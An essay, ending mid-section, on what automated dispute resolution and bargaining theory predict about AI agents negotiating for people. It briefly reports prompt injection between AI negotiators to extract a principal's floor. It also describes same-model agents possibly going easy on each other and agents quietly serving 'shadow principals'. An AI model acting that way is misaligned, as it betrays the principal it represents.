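# What the history of automated dispute resolution predicts about negotiations between AI representatives

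## What automated dispute resolution is and how AI representatives differ from it

Online dispute resolution uses a website or software to settle disputes, with or without a human neutral (a mediator or arbitrator who belongs to neither side). The term has no universal definition, according to Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *The UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*. The most official definition comes from the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL), which in 2016 described "a mechanism for resolving disputes through the use of electronic communications" and related technology. Under UNCITRAL's guidance, the parties first negotiate on a platform, then turn to a mediator and sometimes to an arbitrator, according to Dennis's *UNCITRAL Technical Notes on Online Dispute Resolution*.

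A definition that wide covers both a video hearing before an ordinary arbitrator and a program that closes a case without anyone reading it. UNCITRAL's *Submission from the Inclusive Global Legal Innovation Platform on Online Dispute Resolution* (2026) sorts current platforms into sites that only resolve disputes, complaint systems inside marketplaces, and online case management for conventional arbitration and mediation. Those categories suit a body that writes standards for platforms, but asking who uses the software, and against whom, is more useful for working out what thirty years of such systems imply for bargaining between AI agents.

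### Three roles for software

When software serves as a neutral rule, both parties give it figures or answers, and it applies the same procedure to both. eBay's system worked largely this way. *Designing a Global Online Dispute Resolution System* (Rule, 2017) describes building it around Ethan Katsh and Janet Rifkin's idea, from their book, of technology as a "fourth party", separate from the human mediator, who is the third.

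These systems are neutral only to a degree. eBay set the sellers' fees and decided which listings to promote, and Rule concedes that users rarely saw the company as impartial. Blind-bidding sites, which compare secret offers from the two sides, also had business ties. Ponte reports in *Throwing Bad Money After Bad* that in 2000 Insurance Services Office, a firm serving insurers, bought 16 percent of the company behind the blind-bidding site clickNsettle. By 2012 the same firm was selling insurers a program for valuing injury claims, according to *Low Ball* (Romano and Hunter, 2012), written for the advocacy group Consumer Federation of America.

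A valuation program of that sort serves one party. An insurer's employee enters the claimant's injuries, the program returns a dollar range, and the employee uses that range to bargain with the claimant. The claimant has no comparable tool, and Romano and Hunter say that few consumers know of the practice. The best-known program is Colossus.

An AI representative is an AI agent that a person or firm has authorised to make, accept or reject offers. When each party has one, the agents negotiate with each other. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a trial of this arrangement, in which agents haggled over employees' belongings and closed deals without asking the owners for approval.

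The roles can combine. Two AI representatives could submit their figures to a blind-bidding site, which would then apply its existing rule to a new kind of bidder. This affects how we can use the history, because most of it concerns neutral rules and tools that serve one side.

### A short chronology

Allstate, a large US insurer, introduced Colossus in 1995 and 1996, according to the Idaho Department of Insurance's *Consent Order* (2010). In March 1999 eBay linked to Katsh's mediation pilot, which received about 200 disputes in two weeks, as Katsh recalls in the Judiciary of England and Wales' *The Evolution of ODR (video extract)*. By 2000 Cybersettle, clickNsettle and SettleSmart were offering blind bidding, with insurance claims as a main market. In 2003 eBay brought dispute resolution in-house because an outside mediation service could not handle many of the disputes on its site. The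 European Union ran a platform for consumer disputes from 2016 until March 2025, and closed it partly because it had too few users. On April 15, 2022 three US federal departments opened a portal for disputes between health-care providers and insurers over out-of-network bills, according to the Department of Labor (2023). In December 2025 Anthropic's Claude models bought and sold on behalf of 69 of the company's employees.

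Only the last of these gave each party an AI representative. The others were automated to different degrees. A person mediated the 1999 disputes by email, and certified reviewers consider the offers in the federal process. The others are included because they show how parties behave when a standard procedure handles large numbers of disputes.

### The basic terms in one example

Suppose an injured pedestrian sues a driver. Both expect a court to award about $60,000, and each would spend $20,000 on a trial. A trial would leave the plaintiff with $40,000 and cost the defendant $80,000. These are their reservation values, the worst price each would accept rather than have no agreement. The prices between them form the bargaining range, and its width, $40,000, equals their combined trial costs.

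Both parties prefer any price in the range to a trial, but each extra dollar the plaintiff gets comes from the defendant. So neither wants to reveal their reservation value. A plaintiff who admits they would accept $40,000 can expect an offer of about $40,000.

Blind bidding is one answer to this. Each side submits a secret figure, and software settles the case if the figures meet or come close enough. Ponte describes the terms two services offered in 2000. Cybersettle normally declared a settlement at the midpoint if the bids were within 30 percent or $5,000 of each other. This permitted gap is called the compatibility factor. If the plaintiff demands $70,000 and the defendant offers $55,000, the gap is 21 percent of the demand and 27 percent of the offer, so the case settles at $62,500. SettleSmart allowed a gap of only 20 percent or $5,000 on claims of this size, so the same bids would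 not have settled the case.

Other rules also affected settlement amounts. If the defendant's offer exceeded the plaintiff's demand, the case settled at the demand, so the defendant kept the whole difference. Cybersettle and SettleSmart gave the parties three rounds of bidding. clickNsettle let them keep bidding for about sixty days, provided that each new bid moved at least 5 percent towards the other side. If bidding failed, the parties could return to ordinary negotiation without either having seen the other's bids.

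In final-offer arbitration, an arbitrator decides the dispute but must choose one side's last offer unchanged. If the offers are $70,000 and $55,000, an arbitrator who thinks the claim is worth $60,000 would presumably choose $55,000, the nearer figure. Americans often call this baseball-style arbitration, and the Wisconsin Hospital Association's *No Surprises Act Independent Dispute Resolution Portal Opens* (2022) uses that label for the federal billing process.

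If the pedestrian hires a lawyer or an AI agent to negotiate, the pedestrian is the principal and the lawyer or agent is the representative. The principal has to tell the representative that $40,000 is the floor, and trust the representative not to reveal it or settle too readily just above it.

On the other side, the driver's insurer probably pays. The pedestrian has one accident, but the insurer is a repeat player with many similar disputes, so it can learn from them and shape the process. Rule gives a small example of such influence from eBay, which at first expelled any buyer who collected three strikes for not paying. Professional buyers objected that they ran a greater risk of expulsion because they made far more purchases than other people, and eBay changed the policy to count strikes within a period of time. Their complaint may well have been fair, but an occasional buyer would have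 had little reason to make it.

### When an old system is a good guide

A past system should predict negotiations between AI representatives well when the people behind the bids in both have similar incentives, pay similar costs to bring a dispute, and meet again about as often.

Changing who negotiates need not change the parties' incentives. On eBay, a seller accused of sending the wrong item often stood to gain if no agreement was reached. Rule's team concluded that leaving the outcome to the parties would fail in the hardest cases, so eBay or its payment company, PayPal, decided the disputes that the parties could not settle. If an AI represented that seller, the seller would have the same reason to stall, even if the AI's messages were courteous.

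Filing costs determine which disputes a system receives. Rule observes that it is hard to persuade someone to pay $30 to resolve a $50 dispute, and the average eBay dispute was about $100. Ponte similarly notes that a consumer with a $300 complaint would hesitate to pay $100 more for blind bidding, which might fail. The bidding sites' records therefore describe larger claims, and may be a poor guide to the small ones that cheap AI representatives could bring. Forecasts of volume call for particular caution, since the federal billing portal received nearly fourteen times as many disputes in its first year as the departments had expected.

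Trial costs also affect how much room the parties have to settle and how much they lose if they don't. If AI cut each side's trial costs in the pedestrian's case from $20,000 to $5,000, the bargaining range would shrink to between $55,000 and $65,000, and the parties would lose less by failing to settle. A settlement rate from the years of expensive litigation would therefore need adjusting before it could be applied to these negotiations.

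How often the parties dealt with each other varies widely across the history of automated dispute resolution. Most eBay trades were between strangers, and most buyers bought only one item from any given seller. eBay is therefore a much better guide to two strangers' agents haggling over a bicycle than to a supplier's agent that negotiates with the same retailer every month, where a reputation for toughness or honesty affects later negotiations.

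Four features of AI representatives weaken the comparison even where these conditions hold. The most obvious is that they negotiate through conversation. A blind-bidding site accepts only a number, whereas Anthropic's agents proposed, countered and agreed in ordinary language, with no set protocol. Open conversation lets agents discover trades that a single figure could not express, but it also gives them new ways to do harm. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition between AI negotiators in which some tactics had no human counterpart. One was prompt injection, which means planting text that the other side's model will treat as an instruction. Keeping bids secret does little to protect a principal if the opposing agent can get the principal's own agent to reveal the lowest offer the principal would accept.

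Representatives also differ in ability. In Anthropic's trial, the stronger model got better prices, and the people represented by the weaker one did not notice. Similar inequality existed before, when insurers with valuation software negotiated with claimants who had none. Unequal ability therefore weakens the analogy with neutral rules more than the analogy with one-sided tools such as that software.

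Both representatives may run on the same model, which has less precedent. Every agent in Anthropic's trial was a version of Claude, and one seller's agent greeted a buyer's as "a fellow Claude". Opposing lawyers may have similar training and habits, but they are different people, whereas two copies of a model may share blind spots and interpret signals the same way. This could help them find a deal or lead them to treat each other more gently than their principals would like.

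Finally, AI representatives are easy to copy. Katsh ended the 1999 pilot early because some 200 disputes had overwhelmed its human mediator, whereas Vaccaro and colleagues ran 180,098 negotiations between agents that 278 people had designed. Easy copying complicates the idea of a repeat player, because a pedestrian with a single claim might hire an agent that developers have tested on thousands of similar claims. But an insurer might also rehearse against copies of the pedestrian's agent until it found the lowest offer the agent would accept. It is not obvious which effect would be larger, and the older systems offer little evidence, because nobody could rehearse against a copy of the opposing lawyer.

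This suggests that findings about what a rule rewards should carry over best to AI representatives. A rule that splits the difference favours an inflated demand, so long as the case still settles, whether a person or a model chose the figure. Findings about settlement rates and case volumes should carry over worst, because these depend on costs and habits that AI is likely to change.

### Why direct data are scarce

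Settlements are usually confidential. UNCITRAL reports that every dispute platform that answered a 2025 questionnaire considered confidentiality essential. Some publish anonymised awards or statistics, and others release nothing. Insurers have even less reason to disclose how they configure their own software. Outsiders learned much of what they know about Colossus only because state regulators examined Allstate. The examination covered more than a million pages of documents, as well as data on nearly two million injury claims, according to the Idaho Department of Insurance.

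Accounts that companies and their staff volunteer about their own work call for some skepticism. Rule ran eBay's system and later co-founded a firm that sells dispute-resolution software, and Anthropic tested its own models on its own employees. Both had some choice over what to measure and what to report, though that doesn't make their accounts wrong.

Even full access to the files would rarely reveal the parties' reservation values. In the pedestrian's case, a platform's records would show a settlement at $62,500 or a failure, but not the reservation values of $40,000 and $80,000. An analyst looking at a failed case could not tell whether the procedure had missed a possible bargain or whether no bargain had existed.

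Laboratory experiments fill that gap because the experimenter assigns the reservation values and can count every missed deal, but the participants usually play for small sums and have no business to protect. Bargaining theory is further removed from practice. It shows exactly what a rule rewards, assuming the parties calculate well. Operating data cover large numbers of cases with real stakes, but they don't show what the parties would have accepted. Legal records can include internal instructions and software settings that no company would publish, but they over-represent trouble because regulators and courts tend to look where someone has already complained. A prediction about AI representatives has to draw on all four sources, and it is most credible when a rule's theoretical incentive also affects behavior in the laboratory and among parties with real money at stake.

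## Bargaining theory: what settlement rules and delegation do to offers

Blind bidding hides each side's figure from the other, so an opponent cannot exploit an honest bid. But the bids determine the settlement amount, so both sides still have a reason to shade them. How much they should shade depends on the settlement rule, and economists have calculated this for the kind of rule Cybersettle used.

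### The blind-bidding model

The calculation comes from Gabuthy and Marchand (2004), in *Does Resorting to Online Dispute Resolution Promote Agreements?* In their model the plaintiff's reservation value is vP and the defendant's is vD. Each knows their own value but not the other's, which they think equally likely to lie anywhere in some range. Each submits one secret bid, bP or bD, and the software applies this rule:

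- If bD is at least as high as bP, the defendant pays bP.
- If bD is lower than bP, but adding the compatibility factor δ to it would close the gap, the defendant pays the midpoint of the two bids.
- If bP is higher than bD × (1 + δ), there is no deal.

Most sites set δ at 30 percent, so a defendant who bid 50 would settle with any plaintiff who demanded 65 or less. If they settle, each party gains the difference between the price and their reservation value. If they don't, neither gains anything, because the reservation values already account for the cost and outcome of a trial.

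Gabuthy and Marchand then look for an equilibrium, a pair of bidding strategies that neither party could improve on while the other keeps to theirs. On a scale where the defendant's value could be as high as 100, the equilibrium bids are:

| Compatibility factor | Plaintiff's bid | Defendant's bid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (δ = 0) | 0.5vP + 50 | vD |
| δ = 30 percent | 0.49vP + 50.49 | 0.79vD |

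Without a factor, the defendant bids honestly because its bid cannot affect the price, which is the plaintiff's figure whenever the bids meet. Bidding below vD would only lose the defendant some worthwhile deals. Gabuthy and Marchand compare this to a second-price auction, in which the winner pays the runner-up's bid and so has no reason to bid less than the item is worth to them.

The plaintiff's figure sets the price, so a higher demand brings a larger gain if it succeeds but is less likely to succeed. Suppose a plaintiff would accept 40 and thinks the defendant's value is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. A demand of 70 has a 30 percent chance of gaining 30, for an expected gain of 9. Demands of 60 and 80 each have an expected gain of 8. The best demand is halfway between the plaintiff's minimum and the defendant's highest possible value, or 0.5vP + 50, where vP is the plaintiff's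 minimum.

The injured pedestrian's case from the previous section fits this scale if the figures are in thousands of dollars, with reservation values of 40 for the pedestrian and 80 for the defendant. Without a factor, the pedestrian demands 70, the defendant bids 80, and the case settles at 70. With a 30 percent factor, the pedestrian still demands about 70, but the defendant bids only 63.2. Adding 30 percent to that bid gives about 82, which exceeds the demand, so the software settles the case at the midpoint of the original demand and bid, about 66.6.

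Now suppose the defendant would pay at most 65. Any price between 40 and 65 would benefit both parties. Without a factor, the demand of 70 exceeds the bid of 65, so the case doesn't settle. With the factor, the defendant bids 51.4. Adding 30 percent raises that to only 66.8, and the case still doesn't settle.

The factor adds few settlements because defendants respond to it by bidding about a fifth less. A plaintiff with a floor of 40 would settle with any defendant whose value was at least 68, compared with 70 under the plain rule. If bids had stayed the same, the threshold would have fallen to 54. By the same formulas, if both values could be anything from 0 to 100, the factor would raise the share of cases that settle from 25 percent to about 27 percent, although half of all cases have a price that would benefit both sides.

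Defendants bid less because the factor lets their bids affect the price. Whenever the software splits the difference, each dollar off the defendant's bid saves them 50 cents. A defendant who bids honestly also risks paying more than settling is worth to them. If it is worth 80 and they bid 80 against a demand of 90, they pay 85. Honest bids on both sides could even settle cases that have no bargaining range. If the plaintiff's floor were 75 and the defendant's ceiling 65, the software would settle the case at 70 and leave both worse off. The plaintiff's demand barely changes, because the plaintiff already had to trade a higher price against a lower chance of settling.

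Gabuthy and Marchand connect this to the chilling effect, the tendency of parties to concede less because they expect a rule or an arbitrator to close the gap. In the pedestrian's case, the bids met without the compatibility factor but not with it, so the software closed a gap that its own rule had created. A site would be wrong to count such cases as successes for the factor. The factor only changed the price, which fell by about $3,400 in the defendant's favor.

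The model leaves out a lot. Each party bids only once, whereas Cybersettle allowed three rounds, and Gabuthy and Marchand consider only bids that rise in a straight line with the bidder's value. Attitudes to risk also matter. In the paper that first set out the model, *Online Dispute Resolution and Bargaining* (Gabuthy, 2003), any gain in efficiency comes from the costs of disagreement to risk-averse parties. A risk-averse pedestrian might therefore demand less than the formula predicts, while an insurer with thousands of claims has little reason to worry about any one of them. Still, the direction of the main effect seems fairly robust, and student bidders in Gabuthy and Marchand's laboratory changed their bids in the same direction.

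### The best that any rule could do

One candidate for a better rule is to split the difference, which Chatterjee and Samuelson studied in *Bargaining under Incomplete Information* (1983). A buyer and a seller submit sealed offers, and if the buyer's offer is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the price halfway between them. A defendant who pays to end a lawsuit is like the buyer, and the plaintiff is like the seller. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), Myerson and Satterthwaite report that if both values are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the seller asks for two-thirds of their value plus 25, and the buyer offers two-thirds of theirs plus 8.3. Both parties now shade their offers, but each shades less than the plaintiff did when the plaintiff's figure alone set the price.

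| Rule | Values of 40 and 80 | Values of 40 and 65 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defendant pays the demand, no factor | Bids of 70 and 80, settles at 70 | Bids of 70 and 65, fails |
| The same with a 30 percent factor | Bids of 70.1 and 63.2, settles at about 66.6 | Bids of 70.1 and 51.4, fails |
| Split the difference if bids meet | Bids of 51.7 and 61.7, settles at 56.7 | Both bid 51.7, an exact tie |

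With the split-the-difference rule, parties settle only if the defendant's value exceeds the plaintiff's by at least 25. A plaintiff with a value of 40 and a defendant with a value of 65 settle if the rule counts a tie as a deal, but a defendant with a value of 64 would not settle. The rule settles 28 percent of cases and captures 84 percent of the gains that perfect bargaining would produce. The rule that charges the defendant the plaintiff's demand, without a factor, settles 25 percent of cases and captures 75 percent of the gains. *Experimental investigation of ODR systems* (Hakimov, Kesten and Özyurt, 2023) describes a laboratory experiment designed around similar proportions, in which 28 percent of pairs can settle, 22 percent cannot although a deal would benefit both, and 50 percent have nothing to gain.

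No other rule could beat that 84 percent. Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that, when both values are spread evenly over the same range, this equilibrium yields the highest expected gains of any bargaining game that people would join voluntarily. They also proved a more general theorem. It concerns one seller and one buyer who bargain over a single item for money, under these conditions:

- Each party knows their own value but not the other's, and the two values are independent.
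- Each value could fall anywhere within a continuous range, and the ranges overlap, so nobody can be sure beforehand that a deal would benefit both.
- Both parties are risk-neutral, which means they care only about their average gain.
- Either party can stay out if they expect to lose by taking part.
- No outsider contributes money.

Under these conditions, no procedure can ensure that the parties make a deal if and only if the buyer's value is higher than the seller's.

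The proof covers every possible procedure because any negotiation could be replaced with a trusted broker who asks both parties for their true values and then does whatever they would have done for themselves. If a party could gain by lying to the broker, they could also have gained by bargaining differently, so their original strategy would not have been an equilibrium. It is therefore enough to study brokers to whom both parties would tell the truth. People tell the truth only if it benefits them, and Myerson and Satterthwaite showed that rewarding both sides enough to do so costs more than the deals bring in. With values spread evenly from 0 to 100, an outsider would have to contribute about 16.7 on average, which equals the whole expected gain from perfect bargaining.

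The theorem applies to AI representatives that exchange messages for an hour as well as to two people who type one number each, and making the representatives more eloquent or patient would not change that. If a representative could verify what the claim was worth to the other side, however, the values would no longer be private and the theorem would not apply.

The theorem also doesn't apply to every dispute. If both sides in the pedestrian's case know that they expect the same award, $60,000, then trial costs guarantee a bargaining range and they can settle at $60,000. Settlement becomes harder when each side has private information about the strength of the case or its own trial costs, because a refusal to settle might then be sincere or a bluff. The theorem also assumes that both sides are risk-neutral. Garratt and Pycia show in *Efficient Bilateral Trade* that two parties can trade efficiently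 if they dislike risk enough, or if their wealth sufficiently affects how they value the item. I expect this to help more in a dispute between two individuals than in one where an insurer can average its results over thousands of claims.

### Adding a second issue

So far the parties have bargained only over money. Many disputes also involve other things, such as a reference letter for a dismissed employee or visiting times in a divorce, and this can change the result completely.

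*Strategy-Proof Multi-Issue Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, Management Science, 2025) describes mediation procedures that are efficient, voluntary and strategy-proof. In a strategy-proof procedure, telling the truth is a party's best choice whatever the other party reports. This requirement is stronger than Myerson and Satterthwaite's, under which honesty only has to be the best choice on average against an honest opponent.

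The procedure packages the issues. Suppose a dismissed employee and a firm disagree about compensation and about the wording of a reference. The mediator fixes a list of packages in advance, and the less money a package contains, the better its reference is for the employee. The employee privately reports the least compensation they would accept, and the firm privately reports the most it would pay. The mediator then picks from the packages that both sides find acceptable, following an order of priority also fixed in advance. In one version, the mediator picks the middle package, or the acceptable one closest to it. An employee who exaggerates their minimum compensation gains nothing, because they rule out packages whose better reference would have made up for the smaller payment.

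The assumptions are demanding, and an earlier version, *Efficient and Incentive Compatible Mediation* (Kesten and Özyurt, 2018), explains them most plainly. The parties must have opposite preferences on each issue, and each may have a private walk-away point on the main one. On the second issue, both must prefer any agreement to none, and each must know that the other does. The parties must also be willing to accept less on the main issue in return for enough on the second, which Kesten and Özyurt call "quid pro quo". If each party had a private walk-away point on both issues, the impossibility result would apply again. The second issue also needs at least as many possible outcomes as the main one, so a yes-or-no apology would not be enough if the main issue were a payment with many possible amounts.

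In the published paper's online appendix, Kesten and Özyurt (2024) give an example closer to ordinary haggling. Rescaled to match the figures above, the example has a seller and a buyer who each value an item at either 20 or 60, and who also have an extra 40 to divide if they trade. When the seller's value is 20 and the buyer's is 60, they trade at 40 and divide the extra sum equally. When both values are 20, the price is 20 and the seller receives the whole extra sum. When both are 60, the price is 60 and the buyer receives it. They don't trade if the seller's value is 60 and the buyer's is 20. A seller who values the item at 20 gains 40 by being honest, whichever buyer they meet. If they claimed 60, they would still gain 40 from a buyer who values it at 60, but nothing from one who values it at 20.

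The arithmetic is right, but the example doesn't show that the parties needed a second issue. With only two possible values on each side, they could have made every worthwhile trade by trading at a fixed price of 40 whenever both were willing. Myerson and Satterthwaite give a similar example to show why their theorem needs continuous ranges. The general result in the main paper is stronger support because it allows for many possible walk-away points.

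More issues do not always help, either. Figueroa and Skreta (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*, study two parties who bargain over two different assets and have private values for both. If the assets are worth more together than apart, perfect bargaining is impossible when one party owns both. It can be possible when each party owns one, because each wants to complete the pair. If the assets partly replace each other, perfect bargaining can be possible when one party owns both but is impossible when each owns one.

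This suggests that AI representatives' ability to discuss many issues in ordinary language is useful only in some disputes. They have little to trade in an injury claim that an insurer treats purely as a sum of money. Discovering a second issue in conversation also does not by itself make their procedure strategy-proof, because someone would still need to fix the packages in advance and stick to them.

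### What changes when someone else negotiates

A representative can also change a bargain by limiting what the principal is free to do. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a negotiator often gains by giving up freedom. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Announcing a limit of $16,000 won't convince the seller, but the buyer can make an enforceable bet with a third party and forfeit $5,000 if the house sells to them for more than $16,000. The buyer would then be worse off paying $19,000 than not buying, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

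An agent can serve the same purpose. In another of Schelling's examples, a board of directors authorises an agent to pay at most $16,000 and cannot meet again for months. This works only if the seller knows about the instructions and believes nobody can change them in time.

The other side usually cannot see an AI representative's instructions, and the principal can rewrite them in seconds. An agent that announces a final limit of $45,000 is therefore no more credible than a person who announces one. A principal could perhaps fix this by lodging the instructions with a platform that refused any changes until the negotiation ended. But Schelling noticed that in arrangements of this kind, the seller can offer the third party a modest sum to release the buyer. A platform that wanted to sell commitments would need a reputation for never releasing anyone.

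Commitment is also dangerous when both sides can commit. If the pedestrian locks in a minimum of $60,000 while the insurer locks in a maximum of $50,000, they go to trial despite a bargaining range of $40,000. Schelling describes the same problem with two people negotiating by letter, each of whom might sign a binding offer before receiving the other's. Dutta's more recent *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment* presents a model in which commitment depends on how much a bargainer loses by backing down. Bargainers who are familiar with each other agree at once in that model, but it also has equilibria with delay.

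Representatives can also help both principals. In *Observable Contracts*, Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) prove that in a game where everyone can see the contracts between principals and their agents, any Pareto-optimal outcome can become the only equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if nobody could do better without making someone else worse off. Suppose the pedestrian and the insurer each publicly promise to pay their representative only if the case settles at $60,000. Neither representative then has any reason to hold out for a better price. But $45,000 and $75,000 are also Pareto-optimal, so the theorem is little help in predicting the settlement amount.

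The legal scholars Ronald Gilson and Robert Mnookin argued that two clients in a lawsuit who could not cooperate on their own can do so by openly hiring lawyers with a reputation for fair dealing. Each client may be tempted to hide documents and file needless motions, although both would save money if neither did. They can't rely on each other's promises, partly because they will probably never meet again. But their lawyers might meet many times, and a lawyer who cheated for one client would lose that reputation.

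A popular AI model could build a reputation much faster than a lawyer, since it might take part in thousands of negotiations a day. But an opponent who recognises the model still doesn't know what the principal has told it to do. A lawyer's reputation has value because the lawyer will refuse certain requests, and a model's reputation would similarly have to rest on things it reliably refuses to do for its principal, such as lying about documents. A principal who wanted a ruthless agent could choose a different model, but the other side might notice and learn something from the choice.

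Representatives may also serve themselves. A lawyer who charges by the hour gains from a long dispute, whereas an agent who earns a commission may settle too early. Suppose an agent on a 2 percent commission accepts $55,000 for the pedestrian when another week's work would bring $60,000. That lowers the settlement by $5,000 but the agent's commission by only $100. The company that supplies an AI agent needs to be paid, even though the agent itself doesn't. Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, warn of "shadow principals", such as developers, platforms and advertisers, whose interests an agent might quietly put ahead of the user's. A supplier that charged per settlement would, like the commission agent, have a reason to prefer quick deals, and it could build that preference into every copy of its agent.

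### Eidenmüller's forecast

In *Game Over* (2024), the law professor Horst Eidenmüller argues that AI could make negotiation quick and fair, because software will expose bluffs, estimate each side's reservation value and make bargaining much cheaper. Once both sides can see the range between those values, they would tend to split it evenly. But he expects large firms to prevent this by exploiting what their opponents don't know, since they have more data, better tools and enough negotiations to justify the expense. Even if both sides eventually know everything, he expects large firms to shift the range by improving their own alternatives or worsening the other side's.

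Some of these steps follow from the theory. Lower negotiation costs leave more for the parties to share, and in Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem, private information is what prevents perfect bargaining. If AI revealed the plaintiff's floor and the defendant's ceiling, that obstacle would disappear. Approximate values could also be enough. If both sides learned that the floor was below 50 and the ceiling was above it, they could settle at 50. But as long as the range of possible floors still overlaps the range of possible ceilings, some worthwhile deals will fail.

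The equal split does not follow from transparency. Eidenmüller appeals to Schelling's later idea of a focal point, an outcome that stands out enough for people to coordinate on it. That is plausible for two parties who can't commit themselves. But Schelling's 1956 essay also describes how the first firm offer wins when both parties know the whole range and can make binding offers. An insurer that knew the pedestrian would take $40,000 could commit itself to paying no more than $41,000. Transparency might therefore replace a contest to hide information with a contest to commit first, and I see no reason for that to be fair.

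The better-informed party does not always capture most of the gains, although Eidenmüller says scholars have shown that it does. Several of the papers he cites concern reputation in repeated games, so they fit a retailer and its suppliers better than a single accident. The value of information also depends on the settlement rule. Suppose the insurer discovers that the pedestrian will demand 70. Under the blind-bidding rule without a factor, this is worthless because the insurer must still pay 70 or have no deal. With a 30 percent factor, the insurer can bid just under 54, the lowest bid that still produces a settlement, and pay 62 instead of about 66.6. If the pedestrian discovers that the insurer would pay up to 80, and the insurer bids honestly under the rule without a factor, the pedestrian can demand 80 and take the entire gain.

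Eidenmüller's final step, in which large firms shift the range, is better supported. Anything that improves a firm's alternatives to an agreement moves the range in its favor. Suppose AI cuts the insurer's trial costs from $20,000 to $5,000 while the pedestrian's stay at $20,000. The range narrows from $40,000–$80,000 to $40,000–$65,000, and its midpoint falls from $60,000 to $52,500. These are the values in the second worked case, which failed to settle under both versions of the blind-bidding rule. So the insurer's advantage could lower the price in cases that settle and send more cases to trial.

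Whether only large firms will gain this advantage is an empirical question. AI could also help a pedestrian prepare for trial cheaply, or help a small supplier find another buyer. Stocker and Lehr say that an arms race could favor whoever has the most data and computing power, but that agents could also make it easier for consumers to switch platforms.

Eidenmüller's main example is Walmart, which in 2022 began using a chatbot to renegotiate 89 supplier contracts. It offered suppliers a limited menu, such as longer notice before Walmart could end a contract in exchange for a discount. It reached agreement with 64 percent of the suppliers who took part and saved an average of 1.5 percent on the spending involved. This supports Eidenmüller's claim that large firms will replace open conversation with scripted choices, but it is weak evidence that these firms will capture nearly all the gains,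 since about a third of the suppliers made no deal and the average saving was small. Walmart also did not know its suppliers' preferences and used the menu partly to learn them.

### Predictions for people and machines

The equilibrium bids depend on the rule and on what each party knows. The calculation assumes bidders, human or not, who pursue their own gain and have some idea of how the other side will bid. People are often slow to learn equilibrium bidding, if they learn it at all. A firm could arrive at it by trying several versions of an AI representative and keeping whichever one achieved the best settlements, even if none of the versions could explain the strategy.

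If sites offer AI representatives a compatibility factor, defendants should lower their offers until most of its benefit is gone. This can be tested by comparing total settlement rates with and without the factor, since the number of cases it closes will look impressive whether or not the total rises. If a site instead requires the defendant's offer to at least equal the plaintiff's demand, and sets the payment at that demand, defendants' agents should bid close to their principals' true limits, while plaintiffs' agents should demand much more than their principals would accept.

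Deals should fail most often when the bargaining range is narrow. Under the split-the-difference rule above, every pair whose values are less than 25 apart fails to settle, however skilled the bidders are. Cheaper trials could therefore reduce settlement rates by narrowing this range, even among excellent negotiators, at least while both sides keep their values private. Adding a second issue to the negotiation should help most in disputes where neither side would walk away over that issue.

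A party should get a better price if it gives its representative instructions that the other side can see and that can't be changed, as long as the other side doesn't do the same. If both sides do this without knowing each other's limits, more cases should end without a deal. Instructions that the other side can't see should have much less effect on what it offers, however firmly the representative describes them.

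An AI developer could break the pattern by training its representatives to bid their principals' true values under every rule. I doubt this would last in a competitive market. Under a 30 percent factor, a defendant with such an agent would sometimes pay 85 to settle a claim worth only 80 to them, and would have good reason to switch agents.

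## Laboratory experiments with people using automated settlement procedures

The bidding formulas in the previous section describe parties who calculate well and expect their opponents to do the same. Gabuthy and Marchand compared those formulas with the behavior of 160 students in Lyon, France, who used a copy of the blind-bidding procedure for forty rounds.

Each student kept one role throughout. The experimenters called defendants "buyers" and plaintiffs "sellers". In every round, the software formed new pairs, gave each student a private reservation value and collected one bid from each. Payoffs followed the model behind the formulas. Students received 2 euros per 100 points and earned about 14 euros on average.

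Half the students bid under a 30 percent compatibility factor, while the rest could settle only if their bids met. Gabuthy and Marchand also varied how much the parties' interests conflicted. In the low-conflict games, defendants' values ran from 40 to 100 and plaintiffs' from 0 to 60, so about 94 percent of pairs had a price that would benefit both. In the high-conflict games, defendants' values ran from 20 to 100 and plaintiffs' from 0 to 80, so about 71 percent of pairs had such a price.

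Defendants behaved much as the formulas imply. Without a factor, they offered only 5 or 6 percent less than their true limits. With the factor, their offers fell by about 15 points when conflict was low, almost exactly what the formula gives for a defendant with the average limit of 70. When conflict was high, their offers fell by only about 6 points, although the formula gives a drop of nearly 13. Gabuthy and Marchand think a more serious threat of disagreement made defendants more eager to settle. That is plausible, but the equilibrium doesn't predict it and the experiment didn't test it separately.

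The table compares the students' settlement rates with the rates that follow from the equilibrium formulas. It also gives the students' average earnings in points per round.

| Conflict | Factor | Students settled | Equilibrium bids would settle | Plaintiff earned | Defendant earned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | None | 76.5% | 58% | 15.7 | 22.0 |
| Low | 30 percent | 69.3% | 61% | 13.7 | 19.0 |
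| High | None | 54.3% | 38% | 7.5 | 14.6 |
| High | 30 percent | 57.8% | 40% | 10.0 | 12.1 |

Across both levels of conflict, students settled 65.4 percent of cases without the factor and 63.5 percent with it. The published version of the study, reprinted by Boun My, Igersheim and Massoni (2022) in *Dossier “Economie Expérimentale”*, includes a regression that controls for the parties' reservation values. In that regression, the fall in settlements when conflict was low could be due to chance, but the factor significantly increased settlements when conflict was high.

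Even in the high-conflict games, the extra settlements did not raise the two sides' combined earnings, which were 22.1 points a round with or without the factor. With the factor, plaintiffs gained about 2.5 points and defendants lost the same amount. In the low-conflict games, both sides earned less with the factor.

The operator of a bidding site could easily have missed this. With the factor in place, the students' bids met unaided in only 39.1 percent of cases, so the software appeared to settle another 24 percent that would otherwise have failed. But without the factor, bids met unaided in 65.4 percent of cases. The previous section's warning about counting such settlements as successes therefore applies to real bidders as well as theoretical ones.

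### What the plaintiffs' restraint was worth

Plaintiffs departed from the formulas much more than defendants did. They asked for well over their reservation values, but their demands were 14 to 24 percent below equilibrium. This is the main reason the students settled so many more cases than equilibrium bidders would have.

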